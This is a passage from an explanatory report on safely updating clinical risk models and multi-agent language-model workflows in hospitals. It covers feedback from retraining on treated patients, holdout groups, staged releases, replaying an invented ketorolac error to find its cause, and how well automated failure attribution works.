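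|---|---|---|
| Flagged, kidney injury | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged, no kidney injury | 40 | 70 |
| Not flagged, kidney injury | 40 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

The model has prevented 30 injuries, but the record makes it look much worse than before. If the hospital retrains it on this record, the new version learns that patients like these 100 have a 30% risk. With an alert threshold of 50%, it flags none of them. Doctors stop giving the extra treatment, and the number of patients who develop kidney injury returns to 60.

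A retrained score can also settle at a misleading value. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. A score of 30% leads to a milder treatment, which lowers the real risk to 30%. The prediction is then accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than a 50% risk would justify.

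The problem reaches other models through the shared record. If 20 of the 60 injured patients would have died under usual care and treatment prevents 10 of those deaths, the training data for a later mortality model will contain 10 deaths among these patients instead of 20.

Ordinary treatment may have the same effect. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used records from King's College Hospital in London to predict death within 24 hours from one variable at a time. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, while age did far better. They argue that doctors can treat the causes of low haemoglobin, such as bleeding, but cannot treat age. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because many patients with low haemoglobin have long-standing anaemia and may be in no immediate danger.

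### The simulation on intensive care records

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, a 2023 study of 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. The models never influenced real patients. The researchers changed outcomes in old records to imitate successful treatment, then trained new models on the altered data. They set each alert threshold to give 90% sensitivity and reported three results:

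- A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
- A mortality model built after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15%.
- When both models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These look like percentage points, but the study's preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), shows that they are relative losses. The table gives its main results. (It calculated the relative losses before rounding.)

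| Simulation | Share of correct alerts | Measure | Change | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality model, retrained once | 5% | Specificity | 44% → 27% | 38.6% |
| New mortality model after a kidney model | 5% | Specificity | 63% → 58% | 8.1% |
| New mortality model after a kidney model | 50% | Specificity | 63% → 54% | 14.5% |
| Both together, kidney model | 75% | Effective accuracy | 45% → 33% | 25% |
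| Both together, mortality model | 75% | Effective accuracy | 49% → 35% | 28.2% |

The preprint has no figure corresponding to the lower limit of 9%, but that limit is presumably relative too. A fall in specificity from 44% to 27% is still serious, because false alarms would rise from 560 to 730 among 1,000 patients who survive.

In the first three rows, the second column is the share of correct alerts that doctors acted on and that prevented the outcome. In the last two, it is the share that doctors acted on, whether or not the patient benefited.

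#### How much the assumptions matter

The 39% loss is an extreme case. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell from 60% to 48% when 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, and to 41% when 50% did.

Part of the loss may also come from an assumption about neglect. In the main retraining results, 1% of the patients the model correctly rated low-risk have a bad outcome because staff give them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model has 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. It correctly flags 90 patients and correctly clears 540. If 5% of the correct alerts prevent a death, treatment removes 4.5 deaths from the record, while neglect adds 5.4. The added deaths are among patients the model had rated low-risk, so the retrained model needs a lower threshold to catch 90% of deaths. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining does harm even with little or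 no neglect, but their main results include it.

The result for two models together depends even more on how the study defined accuracy. Once a doctor acted on one model's prediction, the simulation could count the other model's prediction as invalid because the patient's condition had changed. When doctors acted on 75% of correct alerts, this invalidated 5,841 kidney predictions (25%) and 6,962 mortality predictions (30%), out of 23,053 each. These shares nearly match the losses in effective accuracy, so the simulation shows how often a prediction would need refreshing. Many of the invalidated predictions might still have been right.

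The number of predictions that became invalid depended heavily on how often doctors followed the alerts. When they acted on 10% of correct alerts, only 118 kidney and 141 mortality predictions became invalid. A hospital whose staff ignore most alerts has little of this interference, but it also gets little benefit from the models.

#### A check on a deployed model

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. The clinicians disagreed with 34 of them. The researchers then used these observations to simulate retraining. The simulated setting closest to CHARTwatch assumed that about 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome.

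The Toronto researchers estimated that contaminated outcomes changed the area under the curve by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the changes added up over time. In the preprint by Vaid and colleagues, AUROC fell by 9.5% after one retraining at half that rate of prevention. The Toronto result supports the basic mechanism but suggests the damage can build up much more slowly. It comes from a conference poster about one hospital, so neither estimate is a safe default for another model.

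The size of the effect depends on whether alerts help patients, which hospitals often don't know. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials of kidney-injury alerts that changed what doctors did without improving outcomes. In one, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with alerts and 8.6% without. An alert like that would not save high-risk patients and so make them look lower-risk in later data, and it could make them look riskier.

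### When retraining helps

These results can be reconciled with the Western Australian study, in which retraining improved the bed forecasts. That study replayed visits in which nobody had acted on the forecasts, so the outcomes reflected only changes in patients and practice. In the intensive care simulation, by contrast, shuffling the admission dates had little effect, which suggests that the records contained little drift for retraining to correct.

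Drift and feedback usually both affect a deployed model. Suppose better general care lowers the risk of the 100 flagged patients from 60% to 50%, before counting any benefit from the flags.

| Injuries that the flags prevent | Risk in the record | Error if the hospital keeps the old 60% | Error if it retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10 points too high | None |
| One in ten | 45% | 10 points too high | 5 points too low |
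| Half | 25% | 10 points too high | 25 points too low |

Retraining is fairly safe when nobody acts on the score, or when the action does not change the outcome the model predicts. For example, a manager can call in more nurses in response to a bed forecast without changing which patients need admission. A model that issues sepsis or kidney-injury alerts is riskier to retrain because the alerts are meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate the updating strategy at each site where they plan to use a model. The simulation should include a range of values for how often alerts prevent the outcome.

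### Remedies and their costs

#### Recording who was flagged and treated

In Eskenazi's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, a Michigan Medicine news article, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking the people affected by model predictions. A useful record would include the score, the model's version, whether a clinician saw the alert, and what treatment followed. Without it, nobody can later tell which patients the model influenced.

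It is hard to tell what the alert caused. A doctor may have planned to give fluids anyway, and asking for a reason at every alert adds work to a busy shift. Even a perfect record only shows which outcomes are doubtful and does not correct them.

A team can use the record to drop doubtful patients before retraining. In the example, dropping all 100 flagged patients would leave only cases the old model missed, so the new model could not learn what a typical high-risk patient looks like. Colacci and colleagues dropped only flagged patients who did not have the outcome, and found that this may help. In the example, that would leave 30 flagged patients, all with kidney injury, and a model trained on them might estimate their risk at close to 100% instead of 60%. It could still rank patients well, so the team should check calibration as well as AUROC.

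Vaid and colleagues also tried adding an input that marked which patients had received treatment because of an earlier prediction, but the models tended to rely too heavily on it. Neither this nor dropping patients fully restored performance.

#### Holdout groups

A holdout group consists of patients whose scores the hospital withholds from doctors. These patients can receive any treatment, but the model doesn't influence the decision, so their outcomes are suitable for retraining. Patients who had a high score but received no treatment are not a substitute. A doctor may have left them untreated because they looked well at the bedside, and their outcomes would then make a high score seem to indicate less risk than it does.

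Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm from using a holdout group grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the total harm is four times as high. A score with a fixed bias would do eight times as much harm, because it harms each new patient equally. One of these assumptions is that a more accurate score lets doctors prevent more harm.

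Despite this average benefit, the practice may still be unfair to the patients in the holdout group. In the hypothetical department, observing 100 cases in which no flag prompted treatment would require a holdout group of 1,000 patients, 30 of whom would develop a kidney injury that the flags could have prevented.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare a Scottish score that predicts emergency hospital admission over the next year with the Epic Sepsis Model. Withholding the Scottish score probably causes little immediate harm, because family doctors consider it alongside much other information. The Epic Sepsis Model can prompt life-saving treatment within minutes, and the researchers conclude that withholding its alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

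Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a model trained on them may work poorly for those patients. Randomising whole clinics or hospitals gives patients at the same site the same care, but care then differs between sites. A randomised trial usually relies on uncertainty about which treatment is better. That uncertainty disappears once a hospital knows that a score helps, and if the score doesn't help, there is little reason to keep using it.

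When models are deployed together, hiding one model's output from doctors doesn't remove the other models' influence on patient outcomes. For example, doctors who don't see a patient's kidney score may still act on the sepsis alert. This is acceptable if the alert is a stable part of usual care, but if its supplier later changes it, the earlier holdout data no longer reflect current care.

#### Causal adjustment

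A hospital can also estimate what would have happened without the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, first estimate how much treatment changes the outcome. They combine this with the change in how many patients receive treatment to estimate the model's effect, E, on the overall outcome rate. The corrected positive predictive value is:

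PPV = observed PPV − E ÷ share of patients flagged

Suppose treatment lowers the risk of kidney injury by 30 percentage points, and the share of patients who receive it rises from 5% to 15% after launch. Then E is −0.30 × (0.15 − 0.05) = −0.03. The model flags 10% of patients, so the corrected value is 30% + (3% ÷ 10%) = 60%, which matches the true value in the example.

The result depends on the accuracy of the estimated treatment effect. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered risk by 40 points, it would get 70%. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a useful treatment look harmful. Correcting for this requires data on every factor that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, and no statistical test can confirm that none of these factors is missing.

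The method recovered the correct performance in simulations, but Ansari and colleagues have not shown that it works in a hospital. It covers yes-or-no outcomes and models that make one prediction per patient or visit, so it does not fit the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its score every 15 minutes. Chislett and colleagues are sceptical of causal methods in general, because health records rarely capture every intervention and the reason for it.

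When two models act on the same patient, a simpler precaution is to recalculate both predictions whenever treatment changes. Vaid and colleagues recommend this, but it requires fresh data, which can be expensive. If the predictions can't be recalculated, an old kidney score, for example, should at least carry a note that the patient has since received fluids.

### An update that helps on average

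An update can also change which patients the next person or agent sees, even without feedback. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied models that predicted hospital admission three hours after patients arrived in the emergency department. They compared a model retrained on its old inputs with one that also received laboratory results. Each model put the 20% of patients at highest risk on an alert list.

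| Admitted patients without laboratory results | Retrained on old inputs | Laboratory results added |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital: share on the alert list | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Second hospital: share on the alert list | 22.6% | 4.9% |

The update found more admitted patients overall. But doctors order tests more often for patients who look sick, so patients with results took most of the places on the list. An untested patient could drop off the list even though nothing about them had changed. Better calibration did not prevent this, and the researchers saw it in every patient group they checked.

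Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results restored most or all of the lost places on the alert list, while barely reducing overall performance. The study replayed old records, so it can't show whether doctors would have overlooked the missing patients, some of whom may have had blood tests soon afterwards. It is still good evidence that a team should compare old and new model versions separately for patients with different available data. Another agent that reads only the alert list can't recover a patient who has dropped off it.

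### Changes to language-model agents

Changing one agent can alter the next agent's input even when the next agent stays the same. The examples below are from the invented department.

| Change | First agent's new behaviour | Possible effect on the next agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor update | The laboratory agent calls a raised creatinine "mild" and sets the kidney field to "no" | The medication agent proposes ketorolac |
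| New prompt | The intake agent writes shorter histories and omits recently stopped drugs | The diagnosis agent misses a drug reaction |
| Changed tool | The drug database returns a daily dose instead of a single dose | The summary agent presents a day's supply as one dose |
| Accumulated memory | The medication agent stores notes that flagged patients usually did well | It treats later kidney warnings as too cautious |

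The last row shows the same feedback problem occurring through written notes. The earlier patients did well because doctors acted on the warnings, but this isn't recorded in the notes. No one has retrained the model, so a record of model versions would show no change.

Clinical evidence on such changes seems limited. Most of the agents in the evidence map by Xu and colleagues have no peer-reviewed evaluation, let alone a comparison of two versions. The Stanford and rare-disease experiments showed that replacing one agent's model can noticeably change the whole system's accuracy. But those experiments swapped different models, and consecutive versions of one model may differ less.

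Behavioural drift is even harder to measure because agents vary from run to run. Suppose the medication agent checked the original laboratory result in 19 of 20 runs last month and in 15 of 20 this month. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. If the counts were 190 and 150 out of 200, a difference that large would very rarely arise by chance.

A test of final answers could easily miss this change. If only 1% of cases contain an error that the check would catch, a fall in checking from 95% to 75% lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. But the share of these errors that get through rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%. Testers should therefore count the checks in the traces and include enough cases with such errors.

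### A procedure for making changes

#### Inventory and pinned versions

The procedure starts with a list of everything that uses each output, including models that it reaches only through treatment and the record.

| Output | Direct users | Indirect users |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney field from the laboratory agent | Medication and diagnosis agents | Summary agent, emergency doctor |
| Kidney-injury risk | Emergency doctor | Mortality model, through treatment and outcomes |
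| Sepsis alert | Nurses and doctors | Kidney-injury model, through changed blood results |

Design diagrams often omit the indirect users. The team can look for them by checking which programs read each field in the record, and by asking clinicians what they do after each alert.

Pinning a version means the system keeps using it until someone approves a change. The team should pin each agent's language model, prompt, tools, reference documents and message format, and save a copy of its memory. A supplier may withdraw an old model, so the contract should require enough notice to test the replacement. The team can also run a few fixed cases every day to detect unannounced changes, repeating each case to allow for random variation.

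The same procedure should cover changes to the hospital's record system. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends reviewing how each model's variables map to the new system before a switch, and closely monitoring inputs and outputs afterwards. It also recommends that frontline clinicians report models that seem to behave differently.

#### End-to-end regression cases

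Regression cases are saved cases that the team reruns after every change. They should include the handoff tests and past failures, and the team should run each one through the whole workflow. The team should then compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old system gets 440 of 500 cases right and the new one gets 448. The new system may have corrected 20 cases and made 12 new errors. If one of those errors is a missed kidney warning, the team may reasonably reject the update.

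Siddappa and colleagues use two similar measures for risk models. They take pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without, and count how many pairs the old model ranked correctly stay correct after the update, and how many it ranked wrongly are fixed. Both counts are necessary because an exact copy of the old model would keep every correct pair and fix nothing.

#### Silent running and staged release

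During silent running, staff still see only the old version's output. The new version needs its own copies of the later agents so the team can see how its output changes the final proposal. It must also be blocked from placing orders or sending messages, since a "silent" agent that can still write to the record may affect care.

Silent running cannot reveal feedback because nobody acts on the new output. The team can begin to observe feedback only in a staged release, starting with one ward or shift. If 300 independent cases pass without a serious error, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1%. That limit may be low enough for appointment reminders, but it is too high for drug doses.

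The team should change one component at a time. If the sepsis alert and the kidney model change in the same week, a rise in kidney warnings could come from either change. The team should also monitor the models it did not change, such as the kidney model after an update to the sepsis alert.

Before releasing a new language model, the team should practise returning to the old one. Restoring the old model does not remove the notes that the new one wrote in patients' records or in another agent's memory. If every output carries a version number, staff can find and check those notes.

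### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Manufacturers of medical devices often need a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer obtain authorization in advance for specific changes to a device. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 for devices with AI, a plan has three parts:

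- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how the modifications affect one another

Describing changes in advance suits a planned update to a single model, such as retraining a brain-bleed detector on images from a new scanner. It works less well when a workflow has several suppliers. A manufacturer can plan changes to its own device, but it may not know that another company's agent reads the device's output, or that the device's alerts change the inputs to a local risk model. The approach also doesn't suit an unannounced update to a general language model, because nobody has described that update in advance. Some clinical software also falls outside the FDA's rules for devices.

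A plan can fail even for a single model if the test data contain feedback. In the example of 100 flagged patients, the retrained model predicts a 30% risk. If the manufacturer tests it on records from when the old model was prompting treatment, 30% of those patients have kidney injury and the prediction looks perfectly calibrated. The new version passes, then stops flagging patients who need treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warned that allowing updates without new approval could let biases of this kind go undetected. The test protocol should state whether the outcomes come from patients whom the model influenced, and how the manufacturer will correct for that.

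A hospital can write a similar plan for its whole workflow that specifies which changes the local team may make alone, which tests cover the agents and models downstream, and who can stop a release. A new prompt for the summary agent might need only the regression cases and a few days of silent running. Retraining the kidney model should also require a check of the mortality model and a decision about which patients' outcomes are fit to use.

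## Tracing a failure to its cause and correcting it

In the invented example, the emergency department has just given ketorolac to a man with failing kidneys. His creatinine is 203 micromoles per litre, but the summary page did not mention his kidneys, and the doctor accepted the proposal to give the drug. A pharmacist notices the error after the first dose, but nobody knows yet whether wrong data, a changed model or a lost message caused it.

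### Before the investigation

The doctor first attends to the patient by cancelling the remaining doses, choosing another painkiller, monitoring his kidney function and telling him what happened. Someone then looks for other patients with both a raised creatinine and an order for a drug that can harm the kidneys. This search should use the laboratory's own records, because the agents' messages may contain the same fault.

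Next, the hospital restricts the system. While the cause is unknown, it is safer to switch off the medication agent and have doctors and pharmacists choose the drugs. Blocking only ketorolac would be too narrow, because doctors also adjust the doses of some antibiotics for patients with poor kidney function. The diagnosis agent reads the same laboratory warnings, so staff should not rely on its rankings either. The team also has to cancel any orders or messages still waiting in a queue.

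The team should save the trace before anyone repairs or restarts anything, because a restart can clear an agent's memory. It should include the analyser's original message, every agent's input and output, the model versions, the prompts and the page the doctor saw. If a supplier runs one of the agents, the hospital should ask the supplier for that agent's logs the same day.

A record of the agents' inputs can help trace a failure, but inputs are easy to neglect because the outputs seem more interesting. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model could find the cause of 220 failures in non-clinical agent systems. The model identified the step responsible in 30% of cases with full traces, and in 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

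### Replaying the case

A replay runs the saved case again in an isolated copy of the system that cannot place orders or write to the record. The team first runs the case unchanged to see whether the system proposes ketorolac again. The team then restores one element at a time: the original data, the earlier version of the laboratory agent's model, and finally the message that should have reached the medication agent. The table shows what the system is expected to propose if there is only one fault.

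| Change in the replay | If the unit was lost | If a model update caused the error | If the orchestrator lost the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ketorolac | Ketorolac | Ketorolac |
| Restore the analyser's original value and unit | Safe drug | Ketorolac | Ketorolac |
| Restore the earlier model version | Ketorolac | Safe drug | Ketorolac |
| Deliver the laboratory agent's actual message | Ketorolac | Ketorolac | Safe drug |

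The last row must use the message the laboratory agent actually wrote. If a clinician instead writes a correct warning into the medication agent's input, the proposal becomes safe in all three columns. This shows the medication agent can respond to a warning, but not why it didn't receive one.

Reading the trace alone might reveal the missing unit, but not whether it mattered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that explanations based on finished transcripts generally have this weakness, because a reader can't tell what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. They want anyone who blames part of an agent's history to change that part, run the agent again from the same point and report the result, or to use a method validated against such tests.

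Replay can also help when nobody can explain an agent's reasoning. In a hypothetical case by Salehi and colleagues, five agents assess a man's lung cancer. One flags a possible tumour in a bone, another assigns stage IVA, and a third recommends drug treatment instead of surgery. An oncologist who asks why would have to reconstruct the reasoning of all five, some of which depends on a proprietary formula and undocumented rules. A team could instead rerun the case without the bone finding and see whether the recommendation changes. This would show whether the recommendation depended on the finding, but not whether the finding was correct.

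The replay has to start before the suspected fault. If it starts after the nurse has given ketorolac, the record already contains the drug, and the medication agent may propose it again because of the existing order. Correcting the kidney message at that point tests the correction on a record that the error has already changed.

#### More than one fault

Restoring one element at a time can fail to find anything. Suppose the unit is missing and the orchestrator also fails to deliver warnings.

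| Change in the replay | What happens | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the unit | The laboratory agent writes a warning, but it does not reach the medication agent | Ketorolac |
| Repair the delivery | There is no warning to deliver | Ketorolac |
| Do both | The warning reaches the medication agent | Safe drug |

The opposite can also happen, where either of two changes corrects the output. Suppose the laboratory agent's earlier model detected that 2.3 had no unit and requested it, but the new version doesn't. Restoring either the unit or the earlier model makes the proposal safe. A team that restores the earlier model first may blame the update and leave the analyser unrepaired, so the next model could produce the same error.

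Three suspected causes give 2³ = 8 combinations of restored and unrestored elements, few enough to run them all. Ten give 1,024, so the team has to use the trace to decide which combinations are plausible.

#### Random variation between runs

A language model's output varies from run to run, so a single replay is weak evidence. Suppose the unchanged case leads to ketorolac in 12 of 20 replays. Even if switching to the earlier model made no difference, one replay with it would have a 40% chance of avoiding ketorolac. If the earlier model leads to ketorolac in only 3 of 20 replays, the evidence is much stronger, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 1% of the time.

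Some failures are too rare to reproduce easily. If the system makes an error in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that 20 replays will all finish without the error, so the team should not close the case as a one-off just because the replays did not reproduce it.

A replay can also be consistently wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated agent task in which tools failed at random, then restored copies of each state. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers restored this position, all 24 states matched the original run.

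The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the differences never changed the final score, so it can't show how often such errors would mislead a hospital. But it is a good reason to compare an unchanged replay with the original trace as well as with other replays. If a supplier hosts the model, an exact match may be impossible, and the team then has to compare how often each outcome occurs.

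### How well automated attribution works

Investigating failures by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling 184 failures of non-clinical multi-agent systems, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

The researchers then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to find the responsible agent and the decisive step, which they defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The widely quoted accuracies of 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step come from two different methods. The table includes both, along with results from 2026.

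| Failures tested | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' 184 failures | GPT-4o reads the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| The same failures | GPT-4o reads one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' 220 failures | A language-model agent searches the full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same failures | The agent also reruns the system to test its suspicions | 66.7% | 33.3% |
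| Zhang and colleagues' 184 failures | DeFA, with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| 300 runs with deliberately inserted errors | DeFA, with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The 14.2% is barely better than random guessing, which would find the right step about 12% of the time. Performance has improved considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. The newer language model, GLM-5.2, explains only a little of the improvement in finding the step, since it found the right one in 17.9% of cases when it simply read the whole log.

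The last row is a poor guide to real incidents. Reading the whole log at once was enough for GLM-5.2 to find 69.7% of the inserted errors, so they were much easier to locate than errors that arose naturally. (The 85.4% also covers only the 89 runs that came from multi-agent systems.)

Even the most accurate method tested on natural failures identifies the wrong step almost half of the time. A hospital could use such a method to choose what to replay first, but not to close an investigation. The method may be more useful for analyzing many failures together. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which agent in one system most often made the decisive error, despite their poor accuracy on individual cases.

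Chen and colleagues' figures in the table assume that the investigator knows the right final answer, which a hospital may not. Without it, accuracy from the full trace fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. The right answer is fairly obvious in the ketorolac case, but it may not be in a disputed diagnosis.

#### Passing on an error or making one

An attribution method has to distinguish an agent that introduces an error from one that repeats it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly finds the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart, Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeats the mistake. Knowing that the answer depended on the program's output would not show where the error began.

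Their method checks whether each receiving agent used its source faithfully. These checks improved step accuracy by 2.4–3.4 percentage points, while a map of the dependencies alone gave mixed results. On three of the sets of failures tested, checking only 13–23% of the handoffs worked at least as well as checking them all.

Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed to. Suppose the laboratory agent misses the raised creatinine, and a checking agent whose job is to compare proposals with the original results approves ketorolac anyway. Zhang and colleagues would blame the laboratory agent, while Chen and colleagues would blame the checker. The hospital should look at both when deciding what to repair.

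### A test in a simulated rehabilitation clinic

At least one study has tested attribution in a medical setting. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) simulated a clinic in which agents plan robot-assisted walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy. All the patients were synthetic. The researchers inserted five kinds of fault, alone or in combination. For example, the diagnosis agent misreported a child's pain, the robot sent false sensor data, or a parent pressed for too many sessions.

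They then asked either one outside language model or the clinic's own agents to identify every faulty component. An answer counted as correct only if it named all the faulty components and no others. The table shows the results of 150 trials with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was the most accurate of three models when the clinic's agents voted.

| Who judged the failure | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| One outside language model | 17.3% |
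| Agents vote after reading the log | 32.0% |
| Agents vote after each reviews the case alone | 63.3% |
| Agents vote after reading one another's reviews | 58.0% |
| Agents vote after also questioning one another | 42.0% |

Discussion made agents worse at tracing the failure to its cause, as it can in a diagnostic panel. In a separate test on a simulated trading firm, the data contained an odd but harmless date error. When DeepSeek agents shared their reviews, many added the analyst connected with it to their list of suspects, and accuracy fell by 49 percentage points. A human incident team could make the same mistake by settling on the strangest entry in the log, so its members should write down their suspicions before they meet.

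The outside model had particular trouble with faults at the start of the chain. Across the three language models, it gave a fully correct answer in only 3 of 180 trials that involved the diagnosis agent. It usually attributed the fault to a later component or reported no fault.

The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the method used the true number of faults. It counted the agents' votes and named that many components. The outside model didn't have this number, and a hospital wouldn't either. Even with this number, the agents using the two other language models were right only 47% and 31% of the time after reviewing the case alone.

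### Matching the repair to the cause

| What the investigation shows | Repair | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the original data corrects the output | Correct the data mapping and reject values without units | Earlier patients may already have been harmed |
| Restoring the earlier model corrects the output | Roll back to that version | It may not suit data or forms that have changed since |
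| Delivering the message corrects the output | Redesign the handoff | Other messages may take the same faulty route |
| A risk score ranks patients well but is too high or too low | Recalibrate it | The ranking stays the same |
| A risk score no longer ranks patients well, although its inputs are correct | Retrain it | The new outcomes may reflect treatment that the old score prompted |
| No repair passes the tests, or nobody can obtain the traces | Retire the system | Staff need another way to do the work |

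Rolling back an update is often the quickest repair, and it can be a sensible temporary one even when the update only partly caused the failure. If the earlier laboratory model flagged missing units, restoring it protects patients while an engineer repairs the analyser's connection, which the hospital should still treat as faulty.

Correcting a data mapping affects only future cases. The hospital also has to find every result that passed through the faulty connection and check which decisions depended on those results. If the bedside analyser has been dropping units for six weeks, other patients besides the man who received ketorolac may have been affected.

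The team then replays the original case many times again, with the repair in place. If 20 replays produce no unsafe proposal, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. The team should also rerun its other saved test cases, since the repair may have made the system too cautious.

Retiring a system is easier to justify if the hospital has already compared it with a simpler alternative. A five-agent workflow that needs a new repair every month may be worse than one agent with a pharmacist's check, even if each repair works. When the hospital retires a system, it also has to disconnect anything that reads the system's outputs, because a missing output could otherwise be treated as a normal result.

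#### Recalibrating a risk score

Logistic recalibration corrects predicted risks without rebuilding the model. It replaces each predicted risk *p* with a new risk *p′*:

logit(p′) = a + b logit(p)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. Changing *a* moves all the predictions up or down, and changing *b* makes them more or less extreme. An analyst estimates both from recent patients whose outcomes are known. The intercept *a* and slope *b* are the same ones Kopanitsa used to measure calibration.

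Suppose a kidney-injury model now overestimates risk, and the analyst finds a = −0.7 and b = 1. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%:

- logit(0.30) = ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.847
- logit(p′) = −0.7 − 0.847 = −1.547
- p′ = 1 / (1 + e^1.547) = 0.175, or about 18%

This correction roughly halves the odds for every patient. A prediction of 50% becomes 33%, and a patient whose score was about 67% before the correction now just reaches an alert threshold of 50%. Fewer patients will trigger an alert, and any agent that reads the score must account for its changed meaning.

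If *b* is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot improve the AUROC. It also cannot replace missing information, so the hospital has to repair the new triage template, which hid which patients had kidney disease. Recalibration could have given everyone the average risk of 12%, but this would have been too low for patients with kidney disease and too high for the rest.

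A single correction can also fail when the model overestimates risk on the wards and underestimates it in the emergency department. Each group then needs its own correction and enough outcomes to estimate it. With only 20 cases of an uncommon outcome, *a* has a margin of error of about 0.5 even if the analyst fixes *b* at 1, so if the measured value is −0.7, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.2 to −0.2.

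If alerts have been preventing kidney injuries, recalibrating on the resulting outcomes makes the model underestimate the risk patients would face without treatment, just as retraining can. Recalibration also adjusts only numbers, so it can't restore a warning that the summary agent left out.

### Who has to act

The developer, the hospital and the clinician control different parts of the repair. The developer or supplier can provide logs, explain what changed and correct its product for other customers. The hospital can switch the system off, repair its own data connections, search for other affected patients and decide when to restart. The clinician can treat the patient, report the event and refuse later proposals that don't fit the case. A hospital that assembled the workflow itself also has to do the developer's work, because no supplier is responsible for how the agents work together.

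Finding the technical cause does not settle who was at fault. Suppose replay shows that the laboratory agent's new model caused the ketorolac proposal. The replay would look the same whether the supplier changed the model without notice or gave notice and the hospital skipped its tests.

*Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 papers, describes a "responsibility gap" in which no single person controls or understands the whole system. One proposal in this literature is to divide responsibility formally among developers, the organizations that deploy the systems, and clinical users. This division would be most useful if contracts stated it before launch, including who must provide traces and how quickly. Another proposal is to secure the logs cryptographically, so that investigators can detect alterations.

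A different position keeps the clinician as the final judge. Salehi and colleagues describe radiologists this way but add that radiologists must be able to understand and confirm the AI's recommendations. This condition is hard to meet. The emergency doctor could have opened the laboratory record and seen the creatinine, but the summary page was meant to make that unnecessary. If the hospital expects the doctor to check every original value, it should allow time for this and count that time among the system's drawbacks.

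Clinicians also risk being blamed because they acted last. Xie and colleagues cite research on human-AI teams in which people tended to accept responsibility for failures, while the system received credit for successes. Chen and colleagues' rule of blaming whoever should have caught the error makes sense for debugging. But if it were used to assign legal responsibility, the doctor would nearly always be held responsible, as the last check in most clinical workflows. It would be fairer to ask who could realistically have prevented the error with the information and time they had.

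### Reporting a failure

#### United States

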